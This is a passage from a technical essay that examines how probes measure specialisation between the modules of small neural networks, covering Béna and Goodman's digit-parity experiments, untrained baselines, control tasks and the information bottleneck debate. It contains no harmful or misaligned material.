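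The 2021 results are less open to this objection. Béna and Goodman checked that every trained network performed well at the parity problem, however many connections it had, and still found that the probe and correlation scores rose only when Q exceeded 0.49. With 100 neurons in each half and connections that could move during training, a sparse network can apparently score highly and still solve the problem.

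### Separate and shared inputs

With separate inputs, the left half does not receive the second picture. Any information it has about the second digit must come through the connections between the halves, or from the first digit if the two are correlated. If the halves had no connections and the digits were independent, F would be high as long as the probes could read each digit from its own half. That division of labour would result from the experimenters' choice of which picture to give each half.

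In this arrangement, F mostly measures leakage. Béna and Goodman say that when the halves receive different inputs, only leakage through the connections can make specialisation collapse. They found that the number of connections was then the main influence on the score.

Shared inputs are a better test of whether training divides the work, because both halves receive both pictures and nothing assigns either digit to either half. Specialisation was substantially lower in these networks than in those with separate inputs, but it did not disappear. It depended mainly on the number of neurons in each half. When the halves were too small for either to recognise both digits alone, they began to specialise. Leakage can't explain this result, because each half receives both pictures directly and can learn about either digit without the connections. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for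 Béna and Goodman's view that scarcity encourages specialisation than the results for separate inputs are.

The plots behind these comparisons show only broad trends. Each plot varies two of three quantities (the size of the halves, the number of connections and the correlation between the digits) and averages over the third. This averaging could hide an effect that depends on all three, such as small halves specialising only when they have few connections. The colours also follow a logarithmic scale that starts at an F of 0.01, so a large change in colour can represent a small change in specialisation.

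### Outputs, bottlenecks and the choice of symbols

Networks specialised more when the two halves fed into one shared set of outputs than when they had separate, competing outputs. With shared outputs, specialisation no longer required extreme limits on neurons or connections. This qualifies the main result, which came from networks with separate outputs. Perhaps sharing outputs means that neither half has to produce the whole answer alone. Béna and Goodman suggest that the shared outputs help to coordinate the halves.

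Adding a bottleneck layer of five neurons before the outputs also increased specialisation overall. Béna and Goodman tentatively suggest that the bottleneck limits how much of the computation the output layer can do, leaving more to the network's two halves. If the output layer could recognise digits from barely processed activations, there would be little need to divide that work between the halves.

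The halves specialised more strongly when Béna and Goodman replaced the digits with handwritten letters from EMNIST, an extension of MNIST, and drew the two letters from separate sets. Learning to recognise a 3 in the first picture presumably helps with recognising a 3 in the second, but learning one set of letters is less useful for reading another, and a half that handled both sets would need more capacity. They compare this setup to a system that combines sight and sound, where the two inputs differ even more.

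Specialisation fell when Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often, and strong correlation between the digits prevented it altogether. They compare this correlation to photographs in which horses tend to appear against green backgrounds and cars against grey ones. In the digit network, a half that encodes the first digit can often predict the second, which lowers the specialisation score even if no information has passed between the halves.

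### A division of labour that the score misses

Networks with separate outputs often came to rely on one half for most of their answers. In the tidy solution, the two halves answer about the same number of problems. Béna and Goodman tracked which half answered over 30 passes through the training data, for networks with p at 0.0016, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Networks with more connections tended to rely more on one half.

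One half can produce every answer only if it has both digits, since either may be the answer. The other half must then send its whole digit, which takes up to 3.32 bits, rather than just the digit's parity. This explains why the pattern became stronger with more connections. The training method may also have encouraged the pattern, although Béna and Goodman did not test this. On each example, the half that lost the competition received its corrections only through the connections between the halves, so a half that won early would have got more direct training.

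Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their measures do not detect one arguable form of specialisation, in which one half of the network determines the output and the other supplies context. Suppose the right half determines the output and a probe can read both digits from it perfectly, while only the first digit can be read from the left half. The right half then scores 0 and the left half 1, so F is 0.5, even though the two halves have clearly different roles. If the right half also sends information back, both digits may become readable from the left half, and F then falls towards 0 even though the right half still determines the output.

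The table lists only the probes' accuracy on each digit, so a difference in how often each module decides the final answer can appear only indirectly, even with better probes. Counting how often each module supplies that answer, as Béna and Goodman did, detects the difference without a probe.

Béna and Goodman note that they measured only the two modules they had built, so they could have missed specialised groups of neurons that cut across both. They also concede that such small networks and simple tasks might prevent specialisation that would appear elsewhere, and that they trained the networks only by supervised learning with backpropagation.

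### How specialisation changes over time

A recurrent network has new activations at every time step, so a researcher can probe it at each one. Béna and Goodman did this for networks with separate inputs and a shared output. They reported the signed score of each half instead of F.

Béna and Goodman first kept the pictures constant and varied when the halves could start communicating. Until then, each half had information only about its own digit. In networks with many connections, specialisation dropped sharply as soon as communication began, then stayed at about the same level. They hypothesise that a constant picture provides all its information at the start, so further communication after the first burst adds little.

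To test this, they added noise that changed at each step. Their example code builds the noise from fragments of five randomly chosen images in the same training batch and blends it into the original image. Each step now gave the halves another partial view of the digits, and so a reason to keep communicating. In networks with many connections, specialisation kept falling after the initial drop, especially when the noise was strong. The hypothesis predicts this, but the result doesn't show what the additional messages contained.

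In the last experiment, each picture began as pure noise and its digit appeared at a random step, while the halves could communicate throughout. Béna and Goodman compared networks with one, 10 and 100 connections between the halves. Neither half was specialised before a digit appeared. When the first digit appeared, the left half became specialised in it. The right half, which was still receiving only noise, began to specialise in the first digit too. Once both digits were present, each half specialised in its own digit, and this specialisation then declined as information crossed between the halves. With more connections, the right half began to specialise in the first digit sooner, and the final decline was faster.

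F would be misleading while only the first digit is visible, because it can be close to 0 when both halves favour the same digit.

Béna and Goodman conclude that specialisation is better understood as a trajectory than as a fixed property of a module. The experiments do show that measured specialisation depends on when one probes. But the network's weights are the same at every step, and so is the way each half responds to its input. When the right half "specialises" in the first digit before its own digit has appeared, its role may not have changed. It contains information about the first digit because the network has not yet received any other digit.

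## Could the probe itself produce the result?

A probe can recognise digits from a network that has learned nothing. In 2021, Béna and Goodman took one half of their digit network and retrained its whole readout, the weights from its 100 neurons to the ten possible answers. The retrained readout identified digits very well, even when the weights inside the half were random. They gave no accuracy figure but concluded that such a probe reveals nothing meaningful about what the half has learned.

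A linear probe can identify digits from an untrained half partly because MNIST digits are easy to tell apart. A linear classifier working directly on the 784 pixels gets about nine in ten right. Each neuron in the untrained half adds up the pixels with random weights and squashes the total. Two pictures of a 7 share many dark pixels, so they tend to produce similar totals, and 100 of these totals preserve enough of the picture for the probe to work. Engineers use the same effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a recurrent network random and train only its readout.

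High probe accuracy can therefore come from the input, from what the probe learned, or from what the module learned during training. A claim that training made the modules specialise needs evidence about what the modules learned during training.

### What the five-neuron layer does

This is why Béna and Goodman had their 2021 probes read only the five-neuron bottleneck layer. They reasoned that five neurons can carry a digit's identity but little else about the picture. The network learned the weights leading into this layer while it trained on the parity problem, so the probe could use only what the trained network had passed on. In an untrained network, the layer would hold five random mixtures of the half's activations, and a probe should do much worse.

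The layer is narrow but has room for both digits, so its width doesn't force each half to drop one and thereby create specialisation. Two neurons can represent the ten possible values of a digit as evenly spaced points on a circle, which a linear probe can tell apart by their direction. Four neurons are therefore enough for two digits.

However, the bottleneck layer changes what the probe measures, because it sits between the half and its outputs and may not carry everything the half contains. Suppose one half recognises both digits, solves the parity problem, and passes only the answer to the bottleneck. In the 2021 experiments, the two digits were never equal, and the answer was equally likely to be the first or the second. A probe on the bottleneck would then name either digit correctly only 50% of the time, even though the half contains both.

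The 2025 probes read each half's activations directly. In the main experiment, each half had 25 neurons, which retain less of a picture than 100 do, so the problem with random weights may have been milder. But 25 is far more than five, and the 2025 article does not report the size of the probing network or the accuracy of a probe on random weights.

### Control tasks

Language model researchers met this problem at about the same time. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving the probe a second task with no structure to find. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its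 tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more powerful probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising the random ones, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo.

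Their comparison between layers bears more directly on specialisation. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6% on the real part-of-speech tags, slightly less than on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. If the two layers had been modules, the choice between accuracy and selectivity would have determined which one looked specialised for parts of speech.

Adapting control tasks from words to pictures takes some care. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag during training and use it on the test set. Each MNIST picture is different, so a probe trained on a random label for each picture learns nothing it can use on new ones. Randomly renaming the ten digits doesn't help either, because calling every 3 a 7 makes the task no harder.

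Image categories offer a better equivalent. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, has 100 kinds of object sorted into 20 groups of five. For each module, a researcher could train one probe to predict the real group and another to predict an invented group, made by assigning the 100 kinds to groups at random. If the probes score 0.80 for real groups and 0.75 for invented ones on module A, but 0.78 and 0.40 on module B, then A seems mostly to keep the 100 kinds apart, while B's activations follow the real groups.

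Selectivity still does not show why a probe does well on invented groups. The probe may be good at memorising, or the module may represent each kind of object so distinctly that any grouping is easy to learn. The second reason is a property of the module, so it is better to report the accuracies on both the real and the invented groups than only the difference between them.

### How quickly the probe learns

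Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training, and their final accuracy doesn't show this difference. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that does. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have a module's activations for a set of inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The measure is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

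In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block is sent uncompressed, at 3.32 bits per digit. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so a label takes almost no bits if the probe confidently predicted it and many if the probe confidently predicted a different one. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount each time.

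In this invented example, probes on modules A and B end up equally good at naming a digit.

| Labels | A: bits per label | B: bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 201–400 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 401–800 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 801–1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total bits | 782 | 1,302 |

Without a probe, encoding the 1,000 labels would take 3,322 bits. A probe on either module reduces this considerably, but the probe on B needs about 800 examples to perform as well as the probe on A does after 100. The digit is easier to learn from module A's representation, which a comparison of final accuracies would not show.

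Voita and Titov pointed out that probes are often not much more accurate on trained representations than on random ones, and that researchers had shown a clear difference only by restricting the probe's size or its training data. The five-neuron layer is one such restriction. Voita and Titov found the difference without a restriction by measuring description length, which was also less sensitive than accuracy to the probe's settings.

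Using it would probably help with the first problem in this section, the readout that succeeds on random weights, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the wiring. If the left half never receives the second picture, a probe on that half will learn the first digit more easily than the second, whether or not the network has been trained.

### What would an unlimited probe find?

All these remedies are based on the assumption that a probe can be too powerful. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They said that researchers who want to estimate how much information a representation contains about a label should use the best probe they can find, because a weaker one only gives a worse estimate.

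Their argument has an awkward consequence. Processing cannot add information about a label that the input did not already contain, a rule known as the data processing inequality. In symbols, if a network computes its activations A from an input X alone, then for any label Y

I(A; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations contain as much information about the label as the input does. A perfect probe would then measure how much the input reveals about the label, so it would give the same result for every such network, trained or not.

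The consequence is worse for two modules. If the digit network has separate inputs and a single connection in each direction, the number that the right half sends depends on the second picture. A computer stores that number precisely enough for thousands of pictures to produce thousands of different values. An unlimited probe on the left half could in principle use the activations there to work out the second picture, and therefore the second digit. It could also recover the first digit from the left half, and both digits from the right half. F would therefore be close to 0 for almost any network with even one connection between its halves, and with shared inputs it would be close to 0 even if there were no connections.

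So a high F always depends on a limit on the probe. The score measures how much information a certain kind of probe can extract from two connected modules, not how much they contain in the strict sense.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) gave this second quantity an exact definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The researcher chooses a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information that activations A provide about a label Y is

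I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A).

H_V(Y | A) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve when given A, where the loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without A. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A) is the ordinary mutual information between A and Y.

Suppose the best linear probe on the left half has an average loss of 0.40 bits for the first digit and 3.10 bits for the second. The left half then provides 3.32 − 0.40 = 2.92 usable bits about the first digit and 0.22 about the second. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. This is why Alain and Bengio's probes could do better at deeper layers.

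The definition doesn't say which family to choose, but one sensible choice is the set of functions that the next part of the network can compute. In the digit network without a bottleneck, each output is a weighted sum of a half's activations plus a constant, and the two halves also receive weighted sums of each other's activations. A linear probe can therefore extract roughly what the network could extract in its next step. Where several more layers follow a module, they may extract far more than a linear probe can, so a low linear score is weaker evidence that the module lacks the information.

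### An untrained network with the same wiring

Restricting the probe doesn't remove the effect of the structure that the experimenters built into the network. An untrained network with separate inputs and few connections between its halves should already get a high F, because its left half receives the first picture directly and almost nothing from the second. Suppose the probes on each half of an untrained network reach 0.80 on that half's own digit and 0.12 on the other. These figures are invented, but they are plausible given how well a readout performs on random weights. F would then be 0.68/0.9, or about 0.76, before any training on parity problems.

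Béna and Goodman call separate inputs a "strong structural prior". Measuring how much of the probe's result comes from this prior alone requires an untrained network with the same inputs, number of neurons and connections.

The baseline would probably change with the number of connections too. Béna and Goodman report that the 2021 networks started with every weight between −0.1 and 0.1. An activation cannot exceed 1 in size, so a single connection can shift the input to one neuron by at most 0.1 at each step. With all 10,000 connections in place, every neuron receives 100 signals from the other half, as many as from its own. More of the second picture will then reach the left half, even without training. F should fall, but it may not reach 0, because each half still receives its own picture directly at every step.

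This is the same pattern that Béna and Goodman found after training. Some of their curve may therefore reflect how information spreads through any network with this wiring. Plotting F for trained and untrained networks on the same axes would show how much. If the trained curve is higher, training separated the digits further. A lower trained curve would mean that training led the halves to share information that random connections would not have passed on.

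Béna and Goodman's 2021 paper gives no specialisation score for an untrained network under any of its three measures, and neither does the 2025 article. The 2021 check of the weight masks compared only performance. Their conclusion that a high Q does not guarantee specialisation still holds, because it rests on low scores in well-separated networks. But the claim that extreme sparsity produces specialisation through training needs the untrained baseline.

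The five-neuron layer would lower the untrained score by an amount that depends on the formula. If a probe on the bottleneck of an untrained half identified that half's own digit with an accuracy of 0.35 and the other digit with an accuracy of 0.11, the 2025 formula, which divides the difference by 0.9, would give 0.24/0.9 = 0.27. The 2021 formula, which divides the difference by the sum, would give 0.24/0.46 = 0.52.

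The baseline is much lower with shared inputs. Both untrained halves receive random mixtures of the same two pictures, so neither should favour one digit by much, and F should be close to 0. Specialisation in small halves with shared inputs is therefore hard to attribute to the wiring.

Other methods can also give misleading results on random networks. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's activations down into features that people can try to label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to models with random weights and to trained ones, and an automated procedure rated the features from both as similarly interpretable. Sparse autoencoders are not probes, but the result shows that studies of larger models still need an untrained baseline.

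Hod and colleagues compared a trained network with random groups of its own neurons. This comparison shows whether the way the neurons are grouped matters, but not whether training produced the difference.

An untrained network is an imperfect baseline because training usually changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, and larger weights carry a stronger signal. A stricter baseline shuffles the trained weights among existing connections of the same type. This preserves the wiring and the mix of strong and weak connections but removes the arrangement learned in training.

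### When the two labels are correlated

A probe can also identify a digit that its module does not represent, if that digit is predictable from the one it does represent. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were equal. Suppose they are equal in 55% of pairs, with the other combinations equally likely, and the left half represents the first digit perfectly but has no other information about the second. A probe for the second digit can then be right 55% of the time by outputting the first.

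After rescaling for chance, 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.50. If the right half is the mirror image, F₀ is 0.50, F₁ is −0.50, and F is 0.50. F is then only half its nominal maximum, even though the halves are as specialised as they can be.

More generally, if the digits are equal in a share e of pairs, and e is at least 0.1, two halves that each carry only their own digit get

F = (1 − e) / 0.9.

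This limit follows from the scoring formula and is not a result that Béna and Goodman report.

| Share of pairs with equal digits | Accuracy on the other digit | Highest F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The loss is surprisingly large for the amount of information involved. When the digits are equal in 55% of pairs, each provides about 0.90 bits about the other. Knowing the parity of an independent digit provides a full bit, but lowers the highest F only to 0.89. The correlation lowers F more because accuracy counts only the probe's best guess, and the correlation makes one digit much more likely than the rest, whereas parity leaves five equally likely digits.

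Béna and Goodman found that strong correlation prevented specialisation. The score itself may account for part of that result, because the highest possible F falls to 0 as e rises towards 1, even if training produces the same division of labour every time. The article does not specify which pairs they used for the probes, so it is unclear whether this limit affected their figures. If they trained and tested the probes on independent pairs, the limit does not apply, and the fall in F reflects a real change in the network.

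The 2021 experiments have a smaller version of this problem. Béna and Goodman allowed only eight second digits for each first digit, so a half that receives only the first digit can guess the second correctly one time in eight. If it also receives the second digit's parity, as in the tidy solution, four possibilities remain and it can guess correctly one time in four. The 2021 formula then gives at most (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.60, which is not much above the 0.52 for the imagined untrained half.

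A researcher can remove the correlation from the probing data without retraining the network. When 55% of the pairs are equal, each of the ten equal combinations is eleven times as common as each of the 90 unequal ones. Keeping all the unequal pairs but only one in eleven of the equal pairs makes all 100 combinations equally common and leaves half of the data.

The probes' training and test pairs should both be balanced in this way. If only the test pairs are balanced, a probe trained to predict the second digit may have learned to output the first instead. It will do badly on the test even if the module also contains some direct information about the second digit, and F will be too high.

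Image categories raise the same difficulty, but balancing is harder. Béna and Goodman's horses are on green backgrounds and their cars are on grey ones, so a module that carries only the background colour will appear to recognise both. Researchers can look for horses on roads and cars on grass to balance the backgrounds, but they can't do this for features they haven't thought of.

### Controls for a fair comparison

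Every module should get the same kind of probe, but identical training settings can still make the comparison unfair. Suppose two modules represent a digit in the same way, except that the activations of one are ten times smaller. With ordinary gradient descent at the same learning rate, each step changes the output of that module's probe by about a hundredth as much. After five passes through the data, the other probe may be fully trained while this one has barely improved. Rescaling each neuron's activations to the same spread removes most of this difference. If the probes still need tuning, the researcher should try the same range of settings for each and choose among them using data kept separate from the test set.

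Comparing modules of different sizes requires another adjustment, because a probe on the larger module has more inputs. If the smaller module has 25 neurons, one can train a probe on 25 neurons drawn at random from the larger one, and repeat this for many draws. Both this result and the result from probing the whole module are worth reporting, because the larger module may contain more information about dogs in total but no more than the smaller one for the same number of neurons.

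All the probes should learn from the same examples. It also helps to repeat the comparison with a more powerful probe and with less training data. If module A's probe is the most accurate on dogs in every setup, the choice of probe is unlikely to explain the result. If that happens only with linear probes, module A may just hold the information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

The untrained networks should then go through the whole procedure, with new probes and several random starts, and their scores should appear beside those of the trained networks. When the modules receive different inputs, a specialisation score is very hard to interpret without this baseline.

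As a last check on the procedure, the researcher randomly shuffles the labels among the examples, trains the probes again and tests them on new examples. For ten equally common digits, their accuracy should be about 0.10. A higher figure suggests a mistake, such as the same picture appearing in both the training and test sets. Repeating the shuffle also shows how far F can rise above 0 by chance. Even an untrained network will pass this check easily, because its activations differ from one digit to another.

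## What does the information bottleneck predict about a module?

Researchers sometimes explain a gap in probe accuracy with the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation keeps the information its task requires and as little other information as possible. In the digit network, each half would keep only its own digit and the parity of the other digit. But the principle describes an ideal, and researchers disagree about whether ordinary training brings a network closer to it.

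### Relevant information at the lowest cost

Lossy compression shortens a signal by discarding part of it. The classical theory gives the shortest possible code for any permitted amount of distortion, but someone must first decide what counts as distortion. A recording of speech contains far more information than a transcript, so a listener who wants only the words can compress the recording much further than one who also needs to recognise the speaker.

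Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed using a second variable to define what is relevant. This variable could be the transcript for the first listener and the speaker's identity for the second. Let X be the input, Y the variable that defines relevance, and T a representation computed from X. The best T is the one that minimises

L = I(X; T) − β I(T; Y).

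The first term is the mutual information between the representation T and the input, so it counts every bit T keeps, relevant or not. The second term counts only the bits about Y, and β sets its weight relative to the first. If β is 0, only compression matters, and the best T maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the best T can become more detailed.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, connect the result to two older ideas from statistics, sufficiency and minimality. A representation T is sufficient if it keeps all the information that the input X contains about Y, so that I(T; Y) = I(X; Y). A sufficient representation is minimal if no other keeps less information about the input. For the task of naming a handwritten 7, a complete copy of the picture, the description "a 7 with a crossbar" and the label "a 7" are all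 sufficient, but only "a 7" is minimal.

In general, β allows a compromise in which T gives up a little relevant information to save a lot of irrelevant information. The digit task is simpler, because the pictures determine the digits (assuming that every digit is legible). T gets all its information about Y from X, so I(T; Y) cannot exceed I(X; T), and therefore

L ≥ (1 − β) I(T; Y).

If β is below 1, the lowest possible L is 0, and a T that keeps nothing achieves it. If β is above 1, L is lowest when T contains all the information about Y and nothing else, so the best representation is the minimal sufficient one, whatever the exact value of β.

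### An ideal half of the digit network

Applying the principle to a module requires choosing Y, and the obvious choice doesn't predict any specialisation. Suppose Y is the answer to the parity problem and T is what the whole network holds at the end. The minimal sufficient T is just the answer, which takes 3.32 bits if all ten digits are equally likely. The network could reach this T whether one half did all the computation or both halves shared it equally. L has no term that favours dividing the computation, so any prediction about one half depends on a prior assumption about what that half does.

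The natural assumption is that the network uses the tidy solution. Béna and Goodman's 2025 networks had to give both versions of the answer, one that reports the first digit when the digits' parities match and one that reports it when they differ. The left half therefore has to supply its digit every time and match it to the correct version. This requires the first digit and the parity of the second, so together they are the left half's Y.

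If the digits are independent and all ten values are equally likely, the first digit has an entropy of 3.32 bits and the parity of the second has 1 bit, so Y has 4.32 bits. With β set to 2, the options for the left half compare as follows.

| What the left half keeps | I(X; T) | I(T; Y) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First digit | 3.32 | 3.32 | −3.32 |
| First digit, parity of the second | 4.32 | 4.32 | −4.32 |
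| Both digits | 6.64 | 4.32 | −2.00 |
| Both digits, 5 bits about the handwriting | 11.64 | 4.32 | 3.00 |

The last three are sufficient, but only the first digit with the parity of the second is also minimal.

A network with two such halves would get an F of 0.89, which is the highest score the tidy solution can get, because a probe can still use parity to identify the other digit one time in five. Béna and Goodman do not report this figure, but it follows from their scoring formula if the digits are independent and uniformly distributed.

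The ideal score also depends on what each half has to do. In the 2021 experiments, the network had to give only one version of the answer. Once the left half has sent its parity signal, it needs its own digit only if the parities match. Otherwise it can discard the digit, because the right half gives the answer. The left half's minimal representation therefore has eleven states, one for each digit and one for when the parities differ.

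With independent, uniform digits, this takes only 2.66 bits. The half passes 50% of the time, and a probe then has to guess the first digit, so its accuracy is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. When the half doesn't pass, the parities match, which narrows the second digit to five possibilities. The accuracy for the second digit is therefore the average of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15. By the 2025 formula, F is 0.40/0.9 = 0.44. (The 2021 experiments left out some pairs of digits, so the exact figures for them would differ.)

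This network divides the work as cleanly as the one that scores 0.89, but it compresses its input more. It scores lower because each half discards its own digit 50% of the time. A researcher who took 0.89 as the bottleneck's prediction for every parity network would wrongly conclude that this one had not specialised.

### From accuracy to bits

Probes produce accuracies, while the bottleneck principle concerns information. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, connects the two. Suppose there are K equally likely classes and a probe is wrong in a share e of cases. Then the module's activations T and the class Y satisfy

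I(T; Y) ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The two subtracted terms add up to the most uncertainty that can remain once the probe has guessed. Someone who knows the guess still needs to learn whether it is right, which takes h(e) bits on average. In the fraction e of cases where it is wrong, they also need to learn which of the other K − 1 classes is correct, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

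For ten digits and an accuracy of 95%, the remaining uncertainty about the digit is at most 0.44 bits, so the module contains at least 3.32 − 0.44 = 2.88 bits about it. At 40% accuracy, this lower bound is only 0.45 bits.

The next table gives this minimum for several accuracies. Its last column gives the most information a module could contain if no probe of any kind could exceed the accuracy in that row.

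| Accuracy | At least (bits) | At most, if no probe could do better (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 1.57 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.97 |
| 0.90 | 2.54 | 3.12 |
| 0.95 | 2.88 | 3.22 |
| 1.00 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

The minimum information that Fano's inequality guarantees can be far below the true amount. The parity of a digit is one bit, but a probe given only the parity can reach an accuracy of at most 0.20, and the inequality guarantees only 0.06 bits at that accuracy. Similarly, if a module narrowed the digit down to two candidates 40% of the time and to three the rest of the time, it would contain 1.97 bits about the digit, but a perfect probe would have an accuracy of only 0.40.

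A real probe may also miss information that another probe would recover, so a module could contain the full 3.32 bits even if a linear probe on it reaches only 0.40.

Suppose the probes on the left half score 0.95 on the first digit and 0.40 on the second. The left half then has at least 2.88 bits about the first digit and between 0.45 and 3.32 bits about the second. These ranges overlap, so the accuracies don't prove that the left half contains more information about the first digit than the second. They do show a difference in usable information, the amount that a chosen kind of probe can extract.

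If the digits are independent, no probe can exceed 0.20 accuracy from the second digit's parity alone, so the 0.40 shows that this half also contains other information about the second digit. It is therefore not the ideal half that the bottleneck principle describes.

### Does ordinary training compress?

The bottleneck ideal helps explain a trained network only if training leads towards it. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that training a deep network solves the bottleneck problem layer by layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby then tested this on a small network whose layers narrowed from 12 inputs to two neurons. The network had to give a yes-or-no label to each of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 zeros and ones. Its hidden neurons used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

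To estimate the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each neuron's activations into 30 equal bins and treated all the values in a bin as the same. They repeated the experiment with 50 random starts. The layers first gained information about the label, in a short phase they called fitting, and then lost information about the input, in a much longer phase they called compression. They attributed compression to randomness in the training algorithm, which estimates each update from a sample of the data. They also believed that compression largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

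Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argued that this is not true of networks in general. If they are right, we can't assume that the digit network will approach the ideal representation without special encouragement. They found compression in networks with tanh but not in networks with ReLU, a widely used activation function that replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the 2018 conference version, they had already rejected, as general rules, the claims that training has two phases, that compression causes good performance on new data, and that random updates cause compression. They reproduced the compression with an algorithm that had no such randomness because it used all the data for every update.

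Another of their results is more relevant to specialisation. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers did compress that part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This compression happened during fitting rather than in a later phase. The left half of the digit network could similarly lose information about the second digit while gaining a larger amount about the first picture. A missing compression phase would therefore not be evidence against specialisation.

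### Infinite information

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that compression in the strict sense is impossible in an ordinary network with tanh neurons, which adds no noise.

Activations are real numbers with unlimited decimal places, so two different inputs almost always produce slightly different activations. Someone who knew the exact activations could therefore tell which input produced them. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X; T) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite, and training can't reduce it in either case.

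The falling curves must therefore have come from the binning. As Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimates for every layer moved towards a constant 12 bits. They concluded that binning measures how tightly the activations cluster. During training, inputs with the same label come to produce similar activations, so more activations fall into the same bin and the estimate drops.

They demonstrated this with a single tanh neuron and four possible inputs: −3, −1 and 1, which share one label, and 3, which has the other. They added a little noise to the neuron's output, which made very close activations indistinguishable. At first the weight was zero and all four inputs gave the same output. As the weight grew, the four outputs separated. Tanh then flattened the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 towards −1, so that two of them merged and then the third joined them. If the inputs are equally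 likely, four distinct outputs carry 2 bits of information about the input, three carry 1.5, and two carry about 0.81. The information therefore rises and then falls, as in the two-phase account, entirely because of how the outputs cluster.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, explains that a network without noise can store information about its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, so giving a layer few neurons doesn't limit how much information it can hold.

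### Noise, quantisation and the state of the dispute

One reply, from Goldfeld and colleagues, is to add random noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use, which makes I(X; T) finite and allows it to change. On MNIST, a noise level of 0.1 barely raised an image network's validation errors, from about 50 to about 51, but a level of 0.5 raised them to about 2,200.

With noise, the tanh network from the 2017 experiment really did compress. But when Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to stop the neurons from reaching their limits, the compression disappeared and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%. They took this as evidence that compression may not be why a network performs well on new data. The ReLU version showed almost no compression.

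Another reply is to make the activations coarser. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so real networks never have infinite information. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of quantised networks, points out that ordinary 32-bit numbers may still be too precise for any loss of information to show. It therefore restricts the network to a much smaller set of values, so that the information can be calculated rather than estimated. The network itself computes with these coarse values, whereas bins are applied afterwards.

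The third option is to replace mutual information with usable information, which is the information a given kind of probe can extract. A linear probe can't read the thousandth decimal place of an activation, so the fine variations that make I(X; T) infinite have little effect on it. This option is closest to what a specialisation test already does, but it no longer measures how much of the input the module has discarded.

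Evidence from other networks also supports the two-phase account. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites several studies that found compression, including one with a ReLU image network trained on MNIST. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier. It also cites 2019 work in which ReLU networks compressed if the task contained both relevant and irrelevant information. These findings make it hard to argue that ReLU networks never compress, but they don't establish the original claim that all deep networks do.

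*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes basing the theory's measure on synergy, the information that several inputs provide together but not separately. In the parity problem, for example, neither digit alone reveals whether the two parities match. In tests on five activation functions, the standard measure showed compression only for tanh, while the synergy-based one showed it for all five.

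That result shows a fall in a new quantity, which isn't evidence that the original one falls too. Westphal and colleagues still used bins, because more exact methods were too slow to run throughout training. They say they wanted to follow trends rather than obtain exact values.

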